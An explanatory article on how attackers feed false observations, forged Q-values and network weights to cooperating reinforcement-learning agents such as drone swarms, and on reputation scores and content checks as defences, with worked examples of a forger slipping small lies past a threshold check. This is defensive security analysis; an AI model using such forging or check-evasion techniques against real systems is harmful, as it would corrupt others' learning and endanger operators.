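# Spoofed observations and learning parameters in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and reputation-based defences

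## What learning agents share and how false messages enter

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (drones, robots, traffic signals, network software) learn by trial and error in the same environment. They often help one another by sending learning messages, which share what the sender has measured, what it has learned, or both. A receiver that uses these messages can learn faster than it would alone, but it also gives every sender some influence over its behaviour, including any attacker posing as a teammate. In one type of defence, each receiver scores its neighbours by how well their past messages agreed with its own experience, listens mainly to those with good scores, and checks each new message before using it. Whether this works depends a good deal on what the agents share and where the shared material enters the learning process.

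### How one agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each step, which is what it can measure of its surroundings and usually only part of the full situation. It takes an action, and the surroundings return a reward, a number that is higher for better outcomes. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from observations. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try them. Because an action's benefits may appear only many steps later, the immediate reward alone is a poor guide.

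Q-learning, a standard method that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, deals with the delay by keeping Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation. In the simplest case the agent holds a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. When it takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′, it changes one entry of the table:

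Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions b available to the agent in s′, so it is the agent's current estimate of the highest return it can get from there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term in square brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate. For example, if the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best next value is 10, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the difference is 5. With α at 0.1, the stored value moves from 5 to 5.5.

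Each new estimate depends on another entry in the same table, so an error in one entry spreads back to the situations that lead to it. The rule updates only the entry for the action the agent took. An agent that always chose the action with the highest Q-value would therefore never find out that it had underrated another action, so learners sometimes try lower-rated actions.

A table becomes unworkable when the observation is a camera image or a long list of radio measurements. A neural network replaces it, taking the observation as input and producing a Q-value for each action. Learning adjusts the network's weights so that the output moves towards r + γ · max Q(s′, b). Because the same weights serve every situation, the network can give sensible values in situations not seen in training, but damage to the weights also affects its values everywhere. Many such learners store past steps in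 a memory and train on random draws from it, so they can learn from the same step several times. The term "learning parameters" covers the numbers that learning adjusts, here Q-values and network weights.

### Why agents share

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made an early comparison between learners that share and learners that do not. Hunter agents chase randomly moving prey on a simulated grid and can see prey only within a limited distance. Tan first gave a hunter a scout, an agent that moves at random and cannot catch prey, but sends its action and observation to the hunter at every step. The hunter can work out the scout's relative position and use it to convert the scout's sightings into directions from its own position. It uses the scout's observation only when it has no prey in view itself. Hunters with a scout needed fewer steps per capture, and the advantage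 grew with the scout's range.

The hunters could also share what they had learned. When two hunters averaged their policies (in effect their tables of Q-values) every 10, 50 or 200 steps, they learned faster than independent hunters, though both groups ended at about the same level. Learning sped up by a similar amount when a hunter gave its partner the full record of a successful chase to replay and learn from. When catching the prey took two hunters, partners that sensed each other or exchanged observations started slowly but eventually reached a level that independent hunters never did.

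These were small simulations with honest partners, and sharing still did not always help. Training got worse when two short-sighted hunters scouted for each other, because neither could stay with the prey long enough for the other to learn to catch up. Tan also remarked that an agent receiving policies can be selective, adopting another agent's decision only where it lacks confidence in its own. The paper treated this selectivity as a matter of efficiency, but it becomes a matter of security when some senders are hostile.

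### Two ways in

A shared observation becomes part of the receiver's view of the state, the s in the update rule, before the receiver chooses an action. Neural networks need an input of fixed size however many messages arrive. *Applications of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Communication in Network Management* (2024), a survey, lists the common ways to fit messages into that input. The receiver can concatenate the messages with its own observation, average them, pass them through another network, or use attention, which computes a weight for each message and takes the weighted sum. Attention weights reflect what was useful in training, so they don't guarantee that a message is true.

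A shared parameter enters the receiver's store of past learning. The usual operation is a weighted average of the receiver's own value and the value it received:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − ω) · Q_own(s, a) + ω · Q_received(s, a)

The weight ω is the learning factor. Two hunters that average their tables equally use ω = 0.5. For neural networks, the same formula applies to every network weight, so the networks must have the same shape. Tan found the same restriction with policies. Only hunters of the same kind could share them, but any hunter able to interpret a recorded chase could learn from it.

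Some systems in the 2024 survey also use messages to compute the reward, for instance when one device in a wireless network confirms to another that an action succeeded. A false confirmation changes r in the update rule, and therefore the Q-values.

The following invented numbers illustrate the difference between the two entry points. Suppose a hunter's Q-values are accurate. When the prey is to the left, moving left is worth 6 and moving right is worth 4, and these values are swapped when the prey is to the right. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the hunter learns what each move was worth immediately after making it.

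Suppose an attacker posing as the scout reports prey on the right when it is on the left. The hunter moves right and gets 4 instead of the 6 it could have had, a loss that ends when the next true observation arrives. The false observation also affects learning, because the hunter records the 4 under "prey on the right, moved right". With α at 0.1, that entry moves a tenth of the way from 6 to 4, falling to 5.8, and no other entry changes. Random draws from a memory can repeat the false record and lower the entry further, and an attacker who sends false observations at every step can do real harm to learning this way.

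Suppose the attacker instead sends a false Q-value of 14 for moving right when the prey is on the left. At ω = 0.5 the merged entry is 0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 14 = 9, which beats the 6 for moving left. The hunter then moves the wrong way each time the prey is on the left, until its own experience corrects the entry enough. After n such moves the entry is 4 + 5 · 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 6 at n = 9, so one message causes nine bad moves, and the attacker need not be present for any of them.

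A false value that is too low can last even longer. If the attacker reports that moving left is worth −2, the merged entry is 2, below the 4 for moving right. The hunter stops moving left, and since Q-learning updates only the entries of actions taken, only an occasional random move left can correct the 2. A single message can carry a whole table of such entries, many of them for situations the hunter rarely meets. Forged network weights are worse in this respect because they alter the output in every situation at once.

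A false observation mainly harms the agent's present decision, while a false parameter stays in the learner. A single wrong move can still have lasting effects, such as a drone collision.

### Who sends false messages

A spoofing attacker is an outsider who poses as a legitimate agent and sends false learning messages, using a radio and some knowledge of the message format. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many agents at once, which is dangerous to any rule that gives each identity equal weight. If a receiver averages the values of four honest neighbours and one attacker, the attacker has a fifth of the weight. If the attacker invents five more identities, its share rises to six tenths.

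An attacker can also alter genuine messages in transit without tampering with identities. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) studies attacks that change the messages reaching a single victim. It notes that earlier attacks either chose which messages to change arbitrarily or targeted teams so small that there was little choice to make. Its method finds the most vulnerable messages, agents and moments using gradients, which measure how strongly a network's output responds to a small change in each input. An attacker that chooses when to act can be harder to detect because it has less need to send a constant stream of false messages.

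A Byzantine agent is a genuine member of the network that may send anything, because it is faulty or because someone has taken it over. *BARD-MARL* (2026) tests ways of detecting such agents among traffic signals. Some of its compromised signals report inverted queue lengths, so that a jammed road looks empty, and others add random noise to their readings. Others misbehave in their actions, by always holding the same phase or by pushing several intersections towards the same phase together. Between 10% and 30% of the agents in these experiments are Byzantine, and the detector receives the true share in advance, which the operator of a real network would not know.

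An otherwise sound agent can send false messages because someone has tampered with its sensor. In *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021) review attacks on the rewards, observations and action commands that pass between a single learner and its surroundings. They conclude that an attacker can steer a learner to a harmful policy with very little effort. In a team, the agent with the tampered sensor shares the false reading along with its true ones, so one attack reaches several learners.

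Jamming blocks messages without falsifying them. In *Reinforcement Learning for IoT Security*, Uprety and Rawat (2021) describe a jammer that transmits interference, either continuously or only when it senses traffic. The interference lowers the signal-to-noise ratio at the receiver, and the messages fail to get through. In a team that shares information, jamming may do more damage than the loss of those messages, because a receiver cut off from its honest neighbours can learn only from the remaining senders. Huang and colleagues observed in 2021 that most research on attacks against reinforcement learning dealt with falsified signals and that few studies covered jamming.

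### Attacks on learning and attacks on finished policies

A reinforcement learner goes through training, testing and execution, when the finished policy is put to use. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides attacks into those made during training and those made after it. In a training-time attack, also called data poisoning, the attacker tries to make the agent learn a policy the attacker has chosen. In a test-time attack, the attacker tries to degrade the performance of an agent that has finished learning, mostly by manipulating its observations or actions. Test-time attacks exploit the known vulnerability of neural networks to small, carefully chosen changes in their input.

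Attackers can send both false observations and false parameters during training, and the damage outlasts the attack. Once training ends, the parameters no longer change and agents have no reason to merge them, so false parameters have no effect. False observations can still mislead agents, but their effect largely ends when the attacker stops sending them. Agents that keep learning while they work are exposed to both for as long as they operate.

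The attacks also differ in what the attacker needs. According to the 2025 paper, existing test-time attacks typically assume broad knowledge of the victim, such as its weights, or the means to train a substitute for it, and real attackers often have neither. To forge a Q-value for a learner that merges whatever it receives, an attacker needs only the message format and a number in a believable range.

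For these reasons, testing a defence in one phase gives little evidence of how it performs in the other. *BARD-MARL*, for example, introduces Byzantine agents only after training, so its experiments don't show what happens when agents learn from Byzantine neighbours.

### Checking the sender and checking the content

Digital signatures are the standard protection against impostors. Each agent signs its messages with a private key, and its teammates verify the signatures with the matching public key. A signature depends on both the key and the message, so changing the message makes verification fail. A sequence number inside the signed message lets receivers reject an old message that an attacker has recorded and sent again. Checking that a message comes from the sender it names is called identity authentication. It usually relies on keys, but robot fleets can also use the physical properties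 of a radio signal.

Signatures stop an outsider who has no key, and they expose messages altered in transit. They also stop Sybil attacks if someone issues exactly one key to each physical agent. If agents can make their own keys and join freely, an attacker can make as many as it likes. Signatures do nothing against a Byzantine agent, because its key is genuine and the signatures on its false messages are valid. The same is true of an agent with a tampered sensor, or an attacker who has captured a drone and extracted its key. Huang and colleagues argue that, for computer systems in general, firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection are not sufficient against resourceful attackers, and that a system must be able to function when some attacks succeed.

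Agents therefore need content authentication, which means checking that a message's contents are plausible. The receiver checks them against its local experience, which is the observations, actions, rewards and learning history that it gathered itself. A hunter that can see an empty cell can reject a message that places prey there. A learner that has moved right fifty times, with results close to 4 each time, has good grounds to reject a Q-value of 14 for that move.

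Agents share information to learn about what they have not seen or tried, so the receiver has no experience of its own to check those messages against. Checking works best where the receiver already has experience and therefore needs the message least. Honest neighbours can also fail the check because they stand in a different place or have learned from different events. A strict check therefore throws away good information, while a lenient one lets moderate falsehoods pass. The receiver can still test a sender where their experiences overlap and use the result as evidence about the sender's other messages.

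### Reputation

Reputation is a score that a receiver keeps for each neighbour and updates from the results of past checks. It rises when the neighbour's messages keep agreeing with the receiver's own experience and falls when they keep conflicting with it. The receiver can use the score to choose which neighbours to exchange learning messages with, which is called cooperative agent selection, and to set how much weight a neighbour's parameters receive in the merge. Other multi-agent research uses reputation to reward cooperation among self-interested agents. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025), neighbours' assessments of an agent reshape its reward, and in *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), such assessments spread from agent to agent.

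Because a reputation score is based on past behaviour, an attacker can send true messages until its score is high and then send false ones. This is a reason to keep checking each new message, whatever the sender's score, as one scheme for drone swarms that transmit video does.

Reputation also depends on identity authentication. Without it, an attacker can send a false message under the name of the receiver's best-scored neighbour. The receiver then gives the message more weight, and if the check catches it, the neighbour's score is ruined. A sender with a bad score can also come back under a new name. Starting newcomers at a low score makes new names less useful to an attacker, but it also means ignoring honest agents that have just joined.

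## Drone swarm video transmission with reputation scores and message checks

Liang Xiao's wireless security group at Xiamen University in China developed the scheme that keeps checking every message, whatever the sender's score. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks Against Adversarial Communications* at the GLOBECOM conference in December 2023. Lv, Xiao and colleagues (2024) returned to it in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Applications Against Adversarial Communications*, published in an information security journal in July 2024. The papers share four of their five authors, according to the group's *Selected Publications* list. Both use "adversarial communications" to mean an attack that feeds false learning messages to agents that are learning together. Their abstracts describe the defence without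 equations, and for most steps more than one calculation would fit the description.

### Sending video past a jammer

The group tested the defence on drones that send video while a jammer tries to block the transmission. *UAV Anti-Jamming Video Transmissions With QoE Guarantee* (Xiao, Ding and colleagues, 2021) had already addressed this task for a single drone. A ground control station sends the drone to film an area that people cannot easily reach, and gives the request a priority. High-priority video, such as footage of a traffic accident, must arrive quickly. Aerial photography can wait longer, but its picture quality matters more.

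In each time slot the drone chooses four settings:

- The quantization parameter sets how coarsely the video encoder rounds off the picture data. A higher value gives less data to send and a worse picture.
- The channel coding rate sets how much redundancy the drone adds so that the station can repair transmission errors. At a rate of one half, the drone sends two bits for every bit of video.
- The modulation type sets how many bits each radio symbol carries. Symbols that carry more bits are easier to misread.
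- The transmit power helps the signal get past the jammer and drains the battery.

These settings pull against one another. Xiao and colleagues measure how fast the drone's buffer of waiting video empties:

E = R_P · (x₂ − 1)/x₂ + R_B · b^(x₃ − 1)

R_P is the rate at which video leaves the buffer for coding, x₂ is the coding rate, R_B is the number of radio symbols per second, and b^(x₃ − 1) is the number of bits per symbol for modulation type x₃. The first part of the sum is negative because the coding rate is below 1, which means that coding adds data the drone must also send. Suppose that video goes to the coder at 1 megabit per second, the coding rate is one half, and the drone sends a million symbols per second. With one bit per symbol, the most robust modulation, E = −1 + 1 = 0, so the buffer never empties and the video can stall. With four bits per symbol, E = −1 + 4 = 3 megabits per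 second, but the station misreads more symbols, which can ruin the video.

The jammer in this model sits on the ground near the control station. The station stays in one place while the drone moves, so the station's receiver is easier to jam. Interference raises the share of bits that the station misreads, and once that share passes a threshold, the station loses the whole packet. Lost packets and compression both reduce video quality. The station estimates the quality of the video it receives and sends the result to the drone, so the drone relies partly on this message to judge how well its transmission is working.

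Xiao and colleagues describe a smart jammer that can move and tune its waveform and power, but to simplify the analysis they have it choose its power at random in each slot. They argue that the method also works against other kinds of jammer.

The drone has no model of the jammer and learns by trial and error. It observes the priority of the task, the state of its radio channel to the station and the received jamming power. Ten possible values for each of three settings and three modulation types would already give 3,000 combinations, and bad trials lose real video. The drone therefore starts from earlier training on other data (transfer learning) and limits its experiments. Learners often explore with the Boltzmann distribution, which picks action a in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how often the learner picks lower-rated actions.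 Xiao and colleagues' "safe" learner modifies this distribution to avoid settings that could break the transmission. In simulation it improved video quality, cut delay and energy use compared with existing schemes, and came close to the theoretical optimum they derived.

### Choosing partners when everyone is honest

Several drones can divide the exploration among themselves. A drone that transmits on one channel learns whether that channel is jammed, and its neighbours can tell it about the other channels. The group developed this idea in several schemes that assumed honest senders.

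*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based UAV Swarm Communications Against Jamming* (Lv, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes a swarm whose drones use shared observations to choose their transmit power and relays (drones that pass on another drone's signal). Each drone bases its policy on its neighbours' observations, the network layout, the channel states and its own recent results. It also uses the swarm's pooled experience, which shortens the slow early stage of learning.

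When the swarm moves fast, the channels change too quickly for a coarse table of situations, so a neural network with four fully connected layers represents the policy instead. Two more networks estimate the average policy so far and the expected long-term benefit. The drone uses both estimates to stabilise its updates, which is difficult in a swarm because each drone's surroundings change as the other drones learn. The scheme outperformed related schemes in both simulations and experiments.

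Exchanging messages with every neighbour uses radio capacity, and when the signal fades badly, messages arrive late or repeat what the receiver already knows. *Efficient Communications for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks* (Lv, Du and colleagues, GLOBECOM 2023) proposes a method in which each drone learns to choose its communication partners. A neural network takes in the drone's own observation, the radio channel states, the similarity between its task and each neighbour's, and the communication overhead of earlier exchanges, then calculates the probability of choosing each option. An attention mechanism extracts the correlation between the shared observations and the drone's own, and the drone adds the result to its state. The drone also uses shared Q-values and network weights to update its own. The method was tested in a simulation of drones avoiding a jammer.

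The journal version, *Efficient Communications in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Applications* (Lv, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), applies this approach to video. Each drone chooses its transmit channel and power, and the similarity between two drones' tasks sets the learning factor ω. The paper reports an experimental gain over a benchmark. It also uses a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no drone can do better by changing only its own choice, to derive bounds on what cooperation can achieve. These bounds assume that all the drones cooperate, so they do not cover a malicious sender.

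None of the criteria in these schemes tests whether a message is true. The channel state indicates whether a message is likely to get through, and the cost measures the resources needed to exchange it. An attacker with a strong transmitter close to its victim would score well on both. If a drone judges task similarity from what its neighbour reports, the attacker can report a matching task. It can also forge the kind of observation that attention favours. A selection rule that works well among honest drones could therefore lead a drone to select the attacker.

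### What the attacker sends

The attacker in the two papers on adversarial communications sends a false received jamming power, false Q-values and false network weights.

Sending a false jamming report takes an attacker very little energy. Xiao and colleagues (2021) penalised a jammer for the energy it uses to interfere, and a jammer has to keep using that energy. One short message can drive a drone off a clean channel without any interference there. A false report that a jammed channel is clear can draw a drone onto it, and the drone then loses video until its own results correct the error. An attacker that can also jam could combine the two by reporting interference on the clean channels so that the drones crowd onto the jammed one.

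In the swarm task, each Q-value rates a choice of channel and power. A false high value for a jammed channel keeps the drone transmitting there, but a false low value for a clean channel does longer-lasting harm, as a low value for moving left did to the hunter that stopped going that way. False network weights affect the drone's choices even for combinations of priority and channel state that it has never encountered.

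False parameters can also spread, because a drone that merges them into its own parameters shares the corrupted result in the next exchange. Its neighbours may accept the corrupted parameters or detect them, and if they detect them, they lower an honest drone's reputation score.

### The defence in order

Each learner first chooses which agents to cooperate with, based on the long-term reward and long-term reputation it expects. If "long-term" means the same here as in a Q-value, the learner can prefer a partner whose messages will increase its reward several steps later, or avoid one that looks useful now but will probably fail later checks.

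It makes sense to estimate both reputation and expected reward. Reputation alone would favour a neighbour that always agrees with the learner's own experience and so adds nothing to it. Reward alone would favour any sender whose messages have helped so far, including an attacker that is building up trust. The abstracts do not describe how the learner combines the two. It could use a weighted sum, in which a large enough expected reward can outweigh a bad reputation. It could instead prevent this by first excluding neighbours with low reputations and then maximising reward among the rest.

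In a large network, the learner cannot keep its estimates of long-term reward and reputation in a table, because the table would need an entry for every set of partners in every situation. A drone in a swarm of five has four possible partners and so 2⁴ = 16 possible sets, counting the choice to listen to nobody. With twenty possible partners, there are 2²⁰ sets, or more than a million. The scheme therefore uses neural networks to make the estimates. These can be inaccurate for a neighbour that the learner has rarely heard from, because the networks have had little training data from it.

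The chosen neighbours then send their learning messages, and the learner compares them with its learning history in the content authentication step. The appropriate comparison depends on the kind of message. A drone can compare a reported jamming power with its own recent measurements on the same channel, and a reported Q-value with its own value for a setting it has used many times.

Network weights are harder to check, since networks from two honest drones can have quite different weights and still give the same outputs. A receiver that compares weights number by number would therefore reject good networks. A more informative test loads the received weights into a spare copy of the network, feeds it situations from the receiver's memory, and compares its outputs with what happened. This test uses some of a small drone's limited computing power. The abstracts do not specify which comparison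 the group uses.

The learner discards messages that fail. It adds the accepted observations to its state, so its next choice of channel and power can account for jamming that it has not measured itself. It merges the accepted parameters with its own using the weighted average given earlier. The learning factor ω, which depended on task similarity in the earlier scheme, now rises with the correlation between local and shared observations. Two drones with similar observations probably face similar radio conditions, so a Q-value learned by one is likely to suit the other.

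Correlated observations also give some protection. An attacker that knows nothing about its victim's surroundings will send observations that don't match, so its parameters will carry little weight even if they pass the check. But the correlation is stronger evidence for the observations than for the parameters sent with them. Drones broadcast by radio, so an attacker in range could listen to its victim's messages, send back a close copy as its observation, and attach false Q-values. The observation would correlate almost perfectly and ω would be high, so the defence would depend entirely on the check of the Q-values.

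Finally, the learner updates each sender's reputation from the result of the check and uses the new scores to choose partners in the next round. A neighbour that the learner does not choose sends nothing to check, so its score does not change. An honest drone that failed once or twice during the noisy early stage of learning might therefore never be chosen again. Q-learning has the same problem with actions it underrates, and the same remedy of occasionally trying low-rated options would work here. Each trial also gives a real attacker another chance to send a message, though the message must still pass the check.

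The group had already worked on scoring others. It published a 2012 paper on indirect reciprocity in mobile networks, a principle under which agents help those who have helped others, and a 2020 paper on a trust mechanism for edge networks, which process data close to the users. It has also published many papers on recognising a transmitter by the physical properties of its signal, which is one way to make sure that a score belongs to the drone that earned it.

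### The tests on drone swarms

The 2023 paper tested the defence in a simulated swarm of five drones against one attacker. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the 2024 journal paper, used both simulation and a physical experiment on the same kind of task, in which a drone swarm transmits video under jamming.

The physical experiment is more useful than simulation for testing whether the check rejects honest messages. In a simulation, honest drones disagree only as much as the modeller makes them disagree. Real radios add measurement errors, reflections and lost packets, so a check that works in simulation may reject honest messages in practice. Judging the check requires the share of false messages it accepts and the share of honest messages it rejects, but the abstracts give neither. Gains in video quality or learning speed cannot replace these figures, because under a severe enough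 attack even a drone that rejected every message would do better than one that believed everything.

The meaning of a reported gain depends on the baseline. Comparison with independent learning, in which drones exchange no messages, shows whether the swarm still benefits from sharing while under attack. Comparison with the group's own scheme for honest senders, run against the same attacker, shows what the whole defence adds. Testing the check without the reputation score, and the score without the check, would show which contributes more. It may well be the check, since a message that fails it is rejected whatever the sender's reputation. Reputation would then mainly reduce exchanges with senders whose messages usually fail, and catch falsehoods too small for the check to detect individually.

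A single attacker is also easy for much simpler defences to handle. If a drone takes the median of five reports, four of them honest, the result stays within the range of the honest reports however extreme the forged one is. With one attacker in a small swarm, a median, which needs no memory of past behaviour, might do nearly as well as a learned reputation. Reputation should help more when there are many attackers, or when only a few neighbours know much about the situation and the learner has to find them.

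### Attackers that adapt or work together

An attacker that knows how the defence works can send false messages that stay just within the limits of the check. If the learner compares a received Q-value with its own current Q-value, each false value it accepts shifts the standard for the next one, so the attacker can move the learner's Q-value a long way in small steps. If the learner instead compares messages with the rewards it recorded itself, the attacker cannot shift the standard through the merge. This check still depends on accurate rewards. In the 2021 task, the drone learns how good the video was from the control station's feedback, so an attacker that can forge the feedback can corrupt the learning history too.

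Techniques for building an attacker that learns already exist. Xiao, Lv and Haoyu Chen, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on false messages, also co-wrote a 2025 paper in the group's list, *Reinforcement Learning Based False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*. Such an attacker, if used against a drone swarm, would try many false messages and keep the ones that pass the checks and do the most damage. It would be a much harder test of the defence than false values that follow a fixed rule.

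In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) train small drones against a strong attacker. The drones avoid collisions by broadcasting their satellite positions to one another. With a set probability, the attacker alters the state that a drone observes in the way that most harms its safety. Zongo and colleagues derive a formula that gives this worst alteration directly, which avoids a slow search at every training step. The computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of values in the state. Drones trained against this attacker in a simulation of crowded airspace had almost no collisions at corruption levels of up to 35%, and did better than drones trained without it.

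These drones learn to act safely even when some of their information is false, without trying to identify who sent it, so an attacker has no reputation to build up and exploit. The adversary corrupts only observations, so the result is no evidence that the drones would withstand false Q-values or network weights. Training also prepares the policy specifically for the kind of corruption it included, and may make the drones more cautious than necessary even when every broadcast is true. A swarm could use both methods, rejecting the information it can identify as false and training to withstand the false information it misses.

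In the Xiamen scheme, each learner scores its neighbours from its own checks, so cooperating attackers cannot raise one another's scores by vouching for each other, as they could in systems where agents share their opinions of one another. But they can take turns, with one lying while the others send true messages, and another taking over when the liar loses its reputation. They can also all send the same small falsehood, each within the limits of the check. If the learner merges messages one after another with ω = 0.2, five such messages leave its own value with only about a third of the total weight.

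### Honest neighbours in different conditions

The check also has to tolerate differences between honest reports. In open air, received power falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter, so if drones measure jamming at their own positions, one that is twice as far from the jammer as its neighbour measures a quarter of the power. A check loose enough to accept that report will also accept a forged one that is wrong by the same factor. A check that corrects for distance can be tighter, but the learner then needs the positions of the jammer and the drones, and the drones' positions may also arrive in messages that could be forged.

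Change over time is a worse problem, because the most valuable warnings are among the most likely to fail a check against past experience. Suppose a channel has been clean for an hour, then the jammer moves onto it and a neighbour reports this at once. The report contradicts the learner's past experience, but so does a false report meant to drive the learner off a clean channel, and the two may be identical. If the learner discards the true report, it loses video and lowers the reputation of the neighbour that warned it.

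The learner can partly remedy this by testing the channel briefly before it decides, waiting for a report from another neighbour it trusts, or reversing a mark against a sender when later experience proves the sender right. To reverse a mark, it must keep rejected messages for a while, which takes a little memory. Because jammers move, a defence for this task needs a remedy of this kind, and the most informative time to test the check would be just after a jammer changes channel.

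### Who has tested it

The group that designed the scheme also ran both tests. Its publication list links to code for a number of its papers from 2017 to 2020, but not for the two on false learning messages. Without code, another group would have to rebuild the scheme, the attacker and the radio environment from the written description, and any of the three could cause a difference in results.

Xiao states on her Xiamen University homepage, *Liang Xiao*, that the IEEE Communications Society put the 2024 paper on its "Best Readings" list for wireless forensics and security in May 2026. This suggests that specialists value the paper, but it adds no new measurements. The group's later titles don't return to false learning messages. The nearest is a 2025 paper on vehicles that share sensor data while an attacker fabricates some of it. That work protects shared perception, whereas the drone scheme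 also protects shared Q-values and network weights. The evidence for protecting those still comes from the 2023 and 2024 tests.

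## Worked example: one learner, honest neighbours and a forger

A calculation small enough to do by hand shows how the merge, the check and the reputation score work. The rules and numbers are illustrative and not taken from any paper, but the steps follow the same order as in the Xiamen scheme.

In each time slot, a drone sends video on channel 1 or channel 2. A slot on channel 1 is worth 10 and a slot on channel 2 is worth 6, because a jammer disturbs channel 2 more. The choice has no effect on later slots, so a Q-value here is an estimate of the reward from one slot. Written as a pair, the true values are (10, 6), and the drone's own estimates are (8, 5). Both estimates are too low, but they are in the right order. The drone uses the channel with the higher estimate, so it is on channel 1.

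Neighbours send the drone their pairs of Q-values, and the drone merges each pair into its own estimates using the weighted average given earlier. The learning factor ω is 0.25, so the drone's own values keep a weight of 0.75.

One sender is a spoofing attacker, the forger, who wants the drone on channel 2.

### One forged message

The forger sends (0, 20). If the drone merges this without checking it, its estimates become 0.75 · 8 + 0.25 · 0 = 6 for channel 1 and 0.75 · 5 + 0.25 · 20 = 8.75 for channel 2. The drone switches to channel 2 and loses 4 in every slot.

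The drone's own experience on channel 2 doesn't bring it back to channel 1. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, so each use of a channel moves that channel's estimate halfway to the reward. The estimate for channel 2 falls from 8.75 to 7.38, then to 6.69, and keeps approaching 6 but stays above it. The estimate for channel 1 stays at 6 because the drone no longer uses that channel. The drone therefore stays on the worse channel until it happens to try channel 1. A single trial is enough to bring it back, because it raises the estimate for channel 1 from 6 to 8.

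The drone now checks each message before merging it. It averages the absolute differences between the two received values and its own, and rejects the message if this score exceeds a threshold of 4. The forged pair scores (8 + 15)/2 = 11.5 and fails, so the estimates stay at (8, 5). An honest neighbour nearby sends (9.5, 6.5), which scores (1.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1.5 and passes. The merge gives (8.375, 5.375), and both values are closer to the truth than before.

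### Five rounds of reputation

Every neighbour starts with a reputation r of 0.5. After each check the drone updates it:

r ← 0.8 · r + 0.2 · (1 if the message passed, 0 if it failed)

Suppose the drone has three neighbours, two honest and one forger, and checks one message from each of them per round. If it then chooses a partner at random, in proportion to reputation, the forger's chance of selection falls like this:

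| Rounds | Honest neighbour | Forger | Forger's chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.320 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.744 | 0.256 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.795 | 0.205 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.836 | 0.164 | 9% |

After five rounds the drone wastes one exchange in eleven on the forger where it used to waste one in three.

*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) uses a similar running average. Its consistency score for each sender also starts at 0.5 and keeps 80% of its old value at each update. A rejected message adds nothing to this score, which is one of four components of the paper's trust score.

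Over a long period, the average of r equals the share of a sender's messages that pass. If a forger alternates between true and false messages, its r therefore moves between about 0.44 and 0.56, and the drone cannot distinguish it from a newcomer. A forger that lies in every fifth message averages 0.8. In this example, a good reputation only brings more invitations to send, because the drone applies the same threshold to everyone. If it relaxed the threshold for senders with high scores, a forger could gain by building up its reputation before sending one large lie.

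A forger with a score of 0.164 can also rejoin under a new name with the newcomer's score of 0.5, which raises its chance of selection from 9% to 23%.

Harsher rules punish repeated lies more. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse agents that repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards and recommend options to one another. If agents trust every recommendation, a single malicious adviser cancels the benefit of cooperating, because it can make them try all the bad options. In the remedy, an agent tries the recommended option and, if it performs badly at time t, ignores the adviser until time t². A bad recommendation at time 10 blocks the adviser until time 100, and another at time 100 blocks it until time 10,000. The first blocks are short because honest agents also make bad recommendations while they are still learning.

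Vial and colleagues prove that cooperation then reduces losses as long as there are far fewer malicious advisers than options. The proof holds even if those advisers give good tips until others trust them. It assumes that every honest agent faces the same average rewards, but drones in different places face different ones.

### Lies small enough to pass

The forger can also keep its messages within the threshold. It first sends (4, 9), which differs from the drone's estimates by 4 on each channel. The score is exactly 4, so the message passes and the estimates become (7, 6). The forger then sends (3, 10), which also scores 4 because the drone now compares it with (7, 6). This message passes too, and the estimates become (6, 7), so the drone switches to channel 2.

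The drone's own learning slows this attack. After the first lie, the drone uses channel 1, receives 10, and raises its estimate for that channel from 7 to 8.5. A second lie of the same size, now (4.5, 10), changes its estimates to (7.5, 7), so it stays on channel 1 and raises that estimate to 8.75. A third lie changes the estimates to (7.75, 8), and the drone switches to channel 2. It receives 6 there and lowers that estimate from 8 to 7. If no further lie arrives, it returns to channel 1 in the next slot.

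A forger that sends a lie in every slot does better. Its fourth lie arrives before the drone can return to channel 1, so the drone stops collecting the rewards that were correcting its estimate for that channel. After the fifth lie and another slot on channel 2, the estimates are (5.75, 7). The forger can now stop, because the estimate for channel 2 will fall towards 6 but never below channel 1's 5.75. The forger has also passed five checks, which give it a reputation of 0.836, the same as an honest neighbour's.

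Attacks of this kind are standard in research on distributed learning. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) includes one called "A little is enough", in which the attacker shifts each number in the honest average by a small multiple of its standard deviation, so that the result still passes a distance check.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, explain why such small lies matter. Honest messages contain random errors, so a lie no larger than those errors is undetectable in any one round, but the lies all push the same way and add up. They prove that any merging rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds can be left with a permanent error, which grows with the share of attackers and the variance of the honest errors. Medians are among the rules that fail, although they handle a single crude forgery well.

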